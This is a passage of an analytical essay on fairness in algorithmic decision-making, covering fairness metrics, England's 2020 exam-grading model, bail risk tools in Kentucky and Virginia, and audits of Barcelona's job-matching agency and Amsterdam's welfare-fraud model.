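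Each assumption supports a different method. If the data describe applicants accurately, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar data similarly. If the groups are alike, it can avoid discrimination by giving each group the same distribution of decisions. A method that works under one assumption fails under the other.

Suppose a college has 600 places and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. On the entrance test, 400 applicants in the first group and 200 in the second scored at least 70. The college could admit everyone who scored at least 70, or the top 300 from each group.

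| | Admit all who score 70 | Admit the top 300 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from first group | 400 | 300 |
| Admitted from second group | 200 | 300 |
| Verdict if the scores are faithful | Fair | Unfair to 100 people in the first group, who lose places to people with less ability |
| Verdict if the groups are alike | Unfair to 100 people in the second group, who lose places to people with less ability | Fair |

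The last row also assumes that the test ranks people correctly within each group. Even if the scores are accurate, the first policy is fair only in a loose sense. Friedler and colleagues prove that no yes-or-no decision can fully meet their definition of fairness, because some nearly identical people, such as applicants who score 69 and 70, must get opposite answers.

The scores cannot settle which verdict is right, because

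gap in the data = real gap + gap created by measurement

The college knows only the left side, which is 20 percentage points. The right side could be 20 + 0, 0 + 20 or anything in between. Data on more applicants would make the total more precise but would not separate its parts. A second test would add another equation but also another unknown, since that test may have its own distortion. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) concludes that the available data usually cannot fully establish how closely recorded outcomes match reality.

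Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college entrance test, work differently for African American students. This is a reason to doubt that the scores are faithful, but it does not show that the groups are alike. Both assumptions may be false. If 350 people in the first group and 250 in the second are actually good enough, each policy turns away 50 people it should have admitted.

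The second assumption can also be a moral claim, which data cannot refute. On this view, the groups may well differ by the time they apply, but the college should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside applicants' control, such as the quality of local schools.

The argument applies mainly to gaps between groups. Someone who objects to a system because its answer changes with the name on an application need only assume that the name is irrelevant to the decision, which is a weaker assumption.

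### Metrics that a perfect model always passes

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell sort fairness metrics by whether they take recorded outcomes as given. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that predicts every label correctly always passes it, as with equal error rates and calibration. The lender that approved 95% of men and 85% of women would pass both, because its predictions were perfect. Metrics that a perfect model can fail, such as equal selection rates, are "bias transforming".

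Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if the model can predict perfectly without using group membership directly.

Wachter and colleagues argue that relying on metrics such as equal error rates is legally risky in the European Union. In their reading, EU non-discrimination law aims for "substantive" equality, which means changing the conditions that hold some groups back as well as treating everyone by the same rules. A rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the decision-maker can show that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Equal error rates don't show this, because they take the existing pattern of outcomes as the standard. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics, which require someone to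 decide openly which differences are acceptable.

The legal argument has limits, several of which its proponents acknowledge. Scholars disagree about what substantive equality requires, and courts have imposed active duties to promote it only in a few narrow areas. Courts also don't expect selection rates to match exactly. A bank could argue that lending only to people who can repay is a legitimate aim. The argument gives a bank reason to prepare a justification, but it does not establish that using equal error rates is unlawful.

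A bias-transforming metric can also bring the inequality back. Conditional demographic parity, which Wachter and colleagues favour, compares selection rates between groups among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. If the lender compares men and women with the same salary, the result leaves out any gap that comes from unequal pay. Wachter and colleagues accept that developers may choose convenient factors, and they recommend publishing the choice so that others can challenge it.

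### Predicting risk as it is

There is a strong case for keeping an accurate forecast and addressing inequality in other ways. The lender with the perfect model would have to make 100 loans to women who will default in order to approve 95% of women. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such loans could bankrupt people in the group the policy is meant to help. The lender could instead refuse 100 men who would repay, but that would help nobody. Enforcing equal pay would address the cause, and a public guarantee for some loans could protect borrowers from part of the risk.

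An accurate forecast can reduce inequality when it is used to decide whom to help. Some US colleges use software called Navigate to predict which students will drop out, so that they can offer those students support. If poverty makes students more likely to drop out, a model that treated rich and poor students as equally at risk would lead colleges to give poor students too little help.

This approach relies on other measures, which may never be taken. A woman who cannot get a loan cannot start the business that might have raised her income, so she is still a poor credit risk the next time she applies. Narayanan says that income requirements for credit look neutral but can be discriminatory where some groups find it much harder to get well-paid jobs. He does not think there is a neutral correction, because every way of dividing scarce resources favours some people over others, and how far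 to intervene is a political choice.

Predicting actual risk seems easiest to defend when acceptance would harm the applicant, as with a loan they could not repay. It is harder to defend for salespeople whom prejudiced customers avoid, because being hired would not harm them.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic led the British government to cancel exams, including A levels, which largely decide university places in England. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the teachers' estimates would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Some schools also estimated more generously than others.

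Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to predict the distribution of grades for each subject at each school. The model based this prediction on the school's past results, adjusted for how well its current students had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking then helped determine who got which grade. For very small groups, where predictions are unreliable, the model gave more weight to the teachers' estimates.

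Suppose a school has 20 mathematics students and the model predicts two As. If five students would have earned an A, three of them get a lower grade because of how other people did in earlier years. A week before the A-level results, Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) warned that the model could affect very able students whose expected results were out of line with their school's history, and suggested that schools appeal. The model predicted the wrong thing for these students, because their grades were supposed to represent their own achievement but depended partly on their school's record.

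Comparing groups could easily miss this. In a year with unusually weak students, the same school would receive too many As, so the errors could cancel out in the averages.

Ofqual defended the model by comparing groups. Its deputy chief regulator said there was no bias because results by social class, ethnicity and sex were "very similar to those in previous years", as Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides students into three groups by socio-economic status. Subtracting the results of the lowest group from those of the highest gives these gaps, in percentage points:

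| Share of A-level entries with | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, teachers' estimates | 2020, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or above | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| B or above | 9.8 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| C or above | 7.1 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

The model's gaps are slightly smaller than those in 2019 at all three levels. The numbers in the table fit two interpretations. If past exam results faithfully represented students' achievement, the smaller gaps are good evidence that the model added no bias against poorer students as a group. But if the groups are really alike, the old gaps came from unequal schooling, and the model reproduced most of that inequality.

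Wachter and colleagues take the second view. They also state that poorer and ethnic minority students disproportionately had their grades lowered. The table only partly supports this. Compared with the teachers' estimates, the model widened the gap at C or above but narrowed it at A or above. Ofqual's later analysis, *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020), found no systemic disadvantage linked to socio-economic status or protected characteristics. But it also compared 2020 with 2018 and 2019, so it could not detect an injustice already present in those years.

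The teachers' estimates can't settle the matter either. Ofqual cites research suggesting that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades more than others'. Nobody sat the exams, so there are no true results to compare with either set of grades.

The public lacked confidence in the model, as Ofqual acknowledges in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), and exam boards issued new grades based on the teachers' estimates. Ofqual later found that the model's grades would have followed the usual relationship between students' backgrounds and results more closely than the final grades did, though the differences were small, according to Schools Week. Ofqual counted this in the model's favour, but a critic of that relationship could consider it a flaw.

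### Deciding without prediction

Wang and colleagues argue that choosing a better target is often not enough, because many decisions should not depend on predictions at all. They object to what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and other sources, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS, Upstart and Navigate.

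One of the seven objections in "Against Predictive Optimization" is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because they are struggling with the work and the other because they are moving to a different city. Tutoring might keep the first student but would do little for the second. Decisions can also change the outcome. Setting a higher bail amount because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.

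Another objection is that many social outcomes are hard to predict. In one study, COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple formula with two features was almost as accurate as COMPAS with 137 features. People may also respond to a target in harmful ways. A proposed US system would have given priority for kidney transplants to patients whom a model expected to live longest afterwards. Younger patients would have had a better chance of a transplant, so people with failing kidneys would have had a reason to neglect their kidneys and need a transplant sooner. This was one reason for rejecting the proposal.

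Wang and colleagues found some evidence for all seven objections in each of the eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. Their alternatives include simple published rules and a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Institutions could also deal with the problem directly, for example by helping defendants get to court instead of detaining those who seem likely to miss a hearing.

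Wang and colleagues had only partial or circumstantial evidence for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, which they attribute partly to companies' secrecy. They chose the eight systems because they were important and had enough documentation, so the results may not apply to all 47. Their conclusion is also about who must provide evidence. They accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms, and that the standard should be lower when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

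Defenders of prediction argue that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella will not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that in every problem they examined, choosing the best action required knowing what the action would cause.

A harder problem for their view is that the alternatives also have faults. Human judgement is often inconsistent and biased. Rules based on categories can be crude, and well-organised groups may lobby for a category that favours them. Many rules also rely on predictions. A minimum driving age, for instance, assumes that younger teenagers would cause more accidents. Such a rule is easy to understand and lets people know in advance when they will qualify, but it treats a careful 15-year-old and a reckless one alike. A lottery avoids predicting which qualified people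 will do best, but it would be a poor way to set bail, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A lottery for college places would still need a minimum standard, and if that is a test score, the college again has to decide whether the scores are faithful.

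## Bias that arises where a system is used

A model can predict the right outcome from accurate records of the right people and still be part of an unfair process, because its effect depends on what people do with its output. Suppose two hospitals buy the extra-care model from the earlier example, which flags 240 of the 300 people in need in each of two groups. One hospital enrols every flagged patient automatically. The other has a nurse phone each of them once, during office hours, and enrols those who answer. In the first group 90% answer, but only 50% do in the second, where more people work shifts and can't take calls. This hospital therefore enrols 216 people in need from the first group and 120 from the second. A test of the model's output would still find the same result at both hospitals, with people in need flagged at equal rates in the two groups.

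This is an example of emergent bias, which arises in the context of use. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Friedman and Nissenbaum introduced the term in 1996 to distinguish it from preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions, and technical bias, which comes from technical constraints. Emergent bias is broader than the deployment bias on Suresh and Guttag's list because it can arise when people use a model for its intended purpose, as both hospitals do.

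A test can still find emergent bias if the tester has the right records. The hospital that phones patients could see the gap by comparing enrolment between the groups. But the developer who tests the model doesn't have those records, and the hospital may assume that the developer's test was enough.

### A fair part in an unfair process

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that most research on fair machine learning examines the wrong object. Their argument has three steps:

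1. Fairness belongs to the whole process that decides what happens to a person, such as a court's handling of bail.
2. A bias test usually examines one component of that process, the model.
3. A process can be unfair even if the component passes, so passing the test does not show that the process is fair.

The third step holds even when every component passes. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who pass both a CV screen and a video test:

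| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would pass the CV screen | 50 | 50 |
| Would pass the video test | 50 | 50 |
| Would pass both | 40 | 20 |

Each of the two tools has an impact ratio of 1, but the employer interviews women at half the rate of men because the tools tend to favour the same men and different women. The teaching text *Science and Technology Studies* summarises this as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair".

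The first step is more controversial. Selbst and colleagues think it is a category error to call a tool fair or unfair apart from its social context. That seems too strong, since face-recognition software that fails on dark-skinned women has a fault that would matter almost anywhere. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that people should care about what finally happens to the person. The conclusion is also only that passing a test is not enough, which leaves open how much failing one proves.

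### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five mistakes, which they call traps, that designers make when they leave out the social setting.

The framing trap is to model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. For example, a developer might guarantee that the racial gap in release rates will stay below a certain size, based only on a bail tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 80% of each group. Judges accept that advice for 95% of the white defendants and 75% of the Black defendants it recommends releasing, and detain everyone else. The release rates are then 76% and 60%, a gap that checking the recommendations alone would not reveal.

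Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. Kentucky's bail assessment treated the lack of a permanent address as a sign that a defendant would miss court. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept (2020) that the charity's homeless clients do return to court with its help. A tool developed where no such help exists would overstate these clients' risk of missing court.

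A designer falls into the formalism trap by treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. US law also treats the four-fifths rule as only a first step. The employer can respond that its test is related to the job, and the applicant can then show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have discriminated less.

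The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour of people around it. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could interpret the images. The policing software described earlier is another example, because it changed the crime records it later learned from.

Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. Early work on facial recognition measured how accuracy differed between groups. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, more recent critics ask whether anyone should use it at all, because police could use a system that is equally accurate for every group to watch poor neighbourhoods more closely. A team that starts by improving the software may never consider whether it should be used.

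The paper that named these traps relies mostly on argument and examples to show that they can occur. Whether they matter in practice depends on how often people's use of a system changes who benefits from it.

### Judges who see the same score

Judges often ignore algorithmic recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one experiment followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, 70% of the time. If they deviated equally often and in the same direction for all defendants, the tool would have less effect but would not necessarily be less fair.

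Kentucky provides unusually clear evidence on this because the state changed its advice without changing how it calculated the scores. From March 2011, officials scored defendants using 12 questions, and judges saw only whether the result was "low", "moderate" or "high" risk. That June, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, so that they could go home before trial without paying. Just before the law, about 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had waived money bail in only 32% of them, as McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*

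Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a law that recommended against money bail for defendants whom an algorithm scored as low or moderate risk. The paper compared how decisions changed for these defendants and for high-risk defendants, to whom the recommendation did not apply. The law raised the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points. But it helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions.

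A gap of this kind can arise even if every judge treats both races alike. Suppose two courts each waived money bail for 30% of defendants before the law. Afterwards, the northern court follows the recommendation more often and the southern court carries on as before:

| After the law | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Northern court | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Southern court | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
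| Both courts | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

If all these defendants have the same score, testing the scoring tool or either court's decisions alone will reveal nothing wrong. The 12-point gap appears only when someone compares decisions across the state.

Some Kentucky judges may also have interpreted the same risk label differently depending on the defendant's race. Megan Stevenson, who had studied the law earlier, told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on Kentucky's courts, the gap between Black and white defendants at the same risk level was not observable before the law. This would be a ripple effect, in which a recommendation meant to reduce detention created a new inequality.

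Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed areas may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. The size of the law's overall effect is also less certain than it first seemed, because the law both added a recommendation and required judges to consider the risk level. In a later version, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. She attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the top of the moderate category to the recommendation itself, down from an earlier estimate of 50%. This version has no separate section on race.

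A rule can have unequal effects without any software. Since 2017, Massachusetts has required judges to consider what defendants can afford when they set bail. The number of white people in pretrial detention then fell by 40% and the number of Black people by 3.1%, according to a Harvard Kennedy School report that Shang (2025) summarises in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

Human discretion can widen or narrow the disparities a tool produces. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that Virginia's courts use when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. They found no evidence that it changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. In the courts that responded most to the tool, racial disparities did increase, partly because judges sentenced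 Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But judges also softened the tool's effect on young people, who tend to get high scores. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that staff in Pennsylvania who screen calls about child neglect reduced the racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations by considering each case as a whole. The decisions people make with an algorithm may therefore be more or less fair than its bias test scores suggest, and the scores alone cannot show which.

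### Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, matches job seekers with employers using a commercial search platform called TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The audit divides the process into seven stages and lists what the agency cannot check at each:

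| Stage | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Employer submits a vacancy | Any set procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| Agency assigns it to one analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| Analyst chooses search terms | A record of the terms |
| TalentClue searches its database | The platform's matching rules, and a record of which filters the analyst used |
| TalentClue returns some profiles | A record of whom it left out |
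| Analyst chooses a shortlist | Reasons for including or excluding people |
| Employer interviews and hires | Systematic records of the results |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's, well above the 0.8 warning threshold. But the agency does not systematically collect outcomes from employers, so these figures may be based on incomplete records.

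The rates at which analysts shortlisted men and women look different once they are divided by type of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

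In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates whom the search matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those on shortlists. Across all sectors, the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates also halved over that period, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap even if nothing became fairer. But these figures imply that the impact ratio, which is women's shortlisting rate divided by men's, rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the fall in rates does not seem to explain all of the change. An audit in either year would have been a poor guide to the system in the other.

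The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Older people may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The impact ratios would not have revealed this absence, because they compare only people in the records. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the agency's candidates with a labour-force survey.

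All of these disparities were found using statistics, mostly the same ratio that ordinary bias audits use. Galdón-Clavell says that an audit of the model alone would miss them, which is true if the audit looks only at overall hiring by sex. But anyone with the agency's records could have divided them by salary and calculated the same ratios. The problem was partly the pooling described earlier.

Tracing the process showed that TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and that the agency keeps no record of when they do. An analyst could have excluded every woman from a search without leaving evidence in the data. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not determine how much of any gap came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. The data also lacked qualifications and work experience, and 24% of records did not give the candidate's gender, so the ratios do not establish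 discrimination.

Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a company that sells audits of this kind, and so has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation that organisations monitor their systems continuously, possibly with help from outside evaluators. An EU research project funded the work, however. The finding about missing records is easier to trust than the claim that such gaps are "the rule, not the exception", which evidence from a single agency cannot support.

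### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam's city government tried hard to build a fair model for picking out welfare applications that needed further investigation, and it tested the model, called Smart Check, before relying on it. Staff had previously picked out these applications by hand. An investigation can be stressful, since officials may demand bank statements or visit people's homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate.

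The city let outsiders examine the project in detail. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports designed its own tests, which the city ran on confidential data, and published the results in 2025. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check used 15 features, none of which explicitly stated a person's gender or ethnic background. The original model gave these results:

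| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

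To correct this, the city reweighted the past investigations the model learned from. Suppose 60% of non-Western applicants and 45% of Western applicants in the training data had needed investigating. Giving less weight to the non-Western cases that needed it, and more weight to the Western cases that did, can bring both rates to about 52%. The model is then less likely to associate signs of nationality with an incorrect application. After reweighting, the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged were almost the same, but the gap between full-time parents and other people widened.

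The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also stated that, as a safeguard, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

In mid-2023 the city ran the corrected model on all incoming applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the bias the city had set out to remove. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The city abandoned the project in November.

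Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while staff normally flagged about 7% of people. The model was therefore likely to flag too many applications, which the city could have fixed by raising the threshold. That does not explain why the bias changed direction. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, and chance may have played a part because the pilot lasted only a few months. Staff, who decided which flags were justified, may also have changed their standard. The city admitted that their criteria were subjective, and during the pilot their decisions had real consequences for applicants.

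The case shows that a correction can fail to carry over to live use, and it is often taken as evidence against technical fixes. But the city discovered the failure by calculating the same statistic on new applications, so its test could detect the problem once it had data from live use. The lesson for other developers is to test on live cases before a system affects many people, and to keep testing afterwards.

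### What a narrow test is good for

Testing a component helps to establish who must fix it. If a vendor's model has unequal error rates, the vendor can't blame the people who use it. When an audit covers only the combined result, everyone involved can blame someone else, and in Barcelona nobody could prove them wrong. Albright recounts a similar defence from the company behind the care algorithm that predicted cost, which called the algorithm's recommendation "just one of many data elements" that doctors use to select patients. In Kentucky, however, a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they had plenty of other information, which weakens this defence.

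Another objection is that critics who take such a broad view may never reach a verdict. If the fairness of a bail tool depends on policing, poverty and local elections, they can always find something else to examine. Selbst and colleagues accept that no evaluation can include everything. They recommend including at least one technical element and one social element, and stating which parts the evaluation covers. For the hospital that phones its patients, an evaluation that covers the model and the nurse's calls is enough to expose the problem.

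That advice works less well when people disagree about what fairness means. When the stakes are high and too little is known, Selbst and colleagues recommend studying a tool's likely effects before introducing it, and in some cases resisting it. This is sensible if the existing process is tolerable, but that process may be biased too. Before Smart Check, Amsterdam's staff wrongly investigated women more often than men. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) estimates that following an algorithm's bail recommendations could cut the jail population it studied by 42% without increasing missed court dates. Black and Hispanic defendants, who accounted for almost 90% of jail spells, would benefit most. The estimate assumes that judges would follow the recommendations, but the evidence from Kentucky and Virginia makes this doubtful.

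Statistical analysis can also cover parts of the decision process outside the model. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) separates the errors of a Virginia bail tool from those of the judges who used it. Among defendants equally likely to miss court or commit another crime, the tool recommended detention more often for Black defendants. Judges were also more likely to detain Black defendants, whatever the tool recommended, and the racial difference in errors was larger for judges than for the tool. These results are estimates from a statistical model, because the outcomes for detained people are missing.

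Comparing outcomes over time can point to causes outside a model. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) followed defendants with COMPAS scores and found no initial racial difference in reoffending within each risk category. After about nine months, a difference appeared among those rated low-risk. The paper suggests that unequal housing, jobs and social support may be responsible. Unequal policing could produce the same pattern, because reoffending was measured by rearrests.

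Much of the evidence for the sociotechnical critique is statistical, including the findings from Kentucky and most of those from Barcelona. These studies needed data on decisions made after the model had produced its output. Where nobody keeps such data, as with the search terms and filters in Barcelona, an auditor has to find out how people work before counting anything.

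## Methods that look beyond the model

An investigator can look for biases that output tests miss by examining how the records were created and how people use a model's scores. This takes longer than running a test and relies more on judgement, but much of it is asking ordinary questions in a sensible order.

### An investigation in six steps

The investigator writes down the decision and the true outcome before looking at any data. For a police force choosing recruits, "a good officer" is too vague an outcome. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* notes that some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with residents, so a model trained on arrest counts will skew the force towards people who make many arrests. Nobody can judge whether arrest counts are a good proxy until the force decides what it wants.

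The next step is to find out who recorded each label and feature and what they based it on. Even an accurate entry can reflect unequal treatment. In an experiment from the 1970s, white students conducting interviews sat closer to white interviewees than to Black ones and talked to them for longer. In a follow-up, interviewers copied both styles, and observers gave lower ratings to people who were treated as the Black interviewees had been. A low interview score can therefore be accurate and still result partly from the interviewer's behavior.

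The remedy also depends on whether the fault is in a feature or in the label. To add numbers to an example from the same paper, suppose a firm has 100 salesmen and 100 saleswomen, and 50 of each will sell well next year. Managers give high ratings to those 50 men, and low ratings to the other men and every woman. A model that predicts next year's sales from these ratings, without knowing anyone's sex, will predict a 33% chance of selling well for everyone with a low rating, because 50 of those 150 people will. The true figure for women is 50%. Adding sex to the model would correct this, though discrimination law may forbid it. But if the firm used the managers' ratings as the label, adding sex would only help the model copy their prejudice.

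She then looks for people who never enter the data. Comparing the records with a survey can reveal a missing group, as it did with older job seekers in Barcelona. But no survey lists the women who decided not to apply to a firm with a reputation for hostility towards women. To learn about them, she would have to ask recruiters, former employees or people who had considered applying.

An analyst can draw her causal assumptions as a graph and note the evidence for each arrow. Suppose a hospital's records show less heart disease in women. One graph might have an arrow from sex to the disease, while a rival graph has an arrow from sex to whether doctors diagnose it. Drawing both helps her see that a second measure of the disease, one that doesn't depend on the same doctors, would help distinguish between them.

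Interviews can reveal routines that nobody wrote down. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists structured interviews with staff about how processes work in practice, and interviews with executives and board members, among the useful kinds of access. At the hospital that phones flagged patients once, during office hours, the nurse could describe the routine and patients could explain why they missed the call. But people may hide their reasons or not know them, so interviews are better for finding out what to count than for measuring a bias.

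Finally, she follows what happens after launch. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of professionals, participants wanted regular audits to find out how models behave in real use. The hospital has to decide in advance to record whom the model flags, whom the nurse reaches and who enrols, or later audits will have nothing to check. Models also go out of date. Some public agencies cannot afford vendor updates to their software and end up with what two researchers have called "zombie predictions", based on conditions that no longer hold.

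Later steps can send the investigator back to earlier ones. For instance, if the nurse mentions that doctors enter some diagnoses only for billing, the investigator has to re-examine the label.

### Datasheets

Much of this work would be quicker if developers wrote down how they made their data. A datasheet explains why someone created a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. A hospital's datasheet might state that the treating doctor recorded each diagnosis, and that the data cover only patients who attended an appointment. An investigator could not learn these facts from the data alone, and they would alert her to possible label bias and sample bias.

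But the datasheet cannot include the number of diagnoses the doctors missed, because the people who wrote it do not know that number. They may not know who failed to get an appointment either. Many other datasets lack adequate documentation. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), developers who work on several fast-moving projects at once tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional. The resulting gaps are especially common in data from outside vendors, whose methods the buyer may never have seen.

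### Whether software makes discrimination easier to prove

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, think that good records could make discrimination easier to prove in software than in people. Their argument has five steps:

1. A gap in hiring rates does not establish discrimination, so a court has to find out how the employer chose. Managers may lie about this, or may not know.
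2. Building a model forces people to make explicit choices. They must decide which outcome to predict, which features to offer the model, and how to train it and on whose records.
3. Once people have made these choices, the model follows mechanically. Any discrimination it adds must come from one of them.
4. An employer can store the data, the objective and the code. An outsider can then inspect them and rerun the process with a different choice.
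5. If the law requires employers to keep these records, courts can trace the source of a gap more reliably than they could by questioning a manager.

One of the paper's examples is a firm that hires people to enter data. It could measure their output by the amount of data they enter or by their hours at work, and women may work fewer hours because of responsibilities at home. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and an investigator retrains the firm's model, making one more change each time:

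| Version of the model | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built, predicting hours at work | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Predicting data entered instead | 37% | 28% | 9 points |
| Also using part-time experience | 36% | 29% | 7 points |
| Also trained more carefully | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

In these invented results, six points of the gap come from the choice of outcome, two from a missing feature and two from careless training. On this argument, the remaining five points reflect differences that existed before the firm built anything. If the firm says it chose hours at work because it values them most, its old performance reviews may be evidence against that claim. If the firm also kept the models it tried and rejected, a court could check whether it passed over an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

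The argument assumes that the records exist. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions over alleged discrimination by algorithms. They report that companies often give investigators incomplete or inconsistent information, because their documentation is poor or they are withholding it. Sometimes the people affected do not know that an algorithm was involved. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that many firms do not store what a court would need, particularly for search and advertising systems that retrain constantly. They suggest that the law could require firms to keep these records, as US law required detailed records of every swap, a type of financial contract, after the 2008 crash.

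Some evidence suggests that such a requirement would help. US mortgage lenders must report data on their loans, and people who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 over alleged racial discrimination could cite research based on those reports. Records also helped the bank behind Apple's credit card defend itself. When New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the card's algorithms discriminated against women, the bank could identify the factors behind each disputed decision, such as income or missed payments. The regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. A manager who had made the same decisions by instinct could not have given such an account. But the list of factors does not show whether the applicants' incomes reflected earlier discrimination.

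Stored records may also omit people's group membership, such as race. The insurer Allstate was sued for allegedly charging minority customers higher premiums, but it kept no information on policyholders' race, so it could not notify the people who might have been entitled to join the case. Under a settlement over housing advertisements, Meta has to estimate race from information such as names and locations, which introduces further errors.

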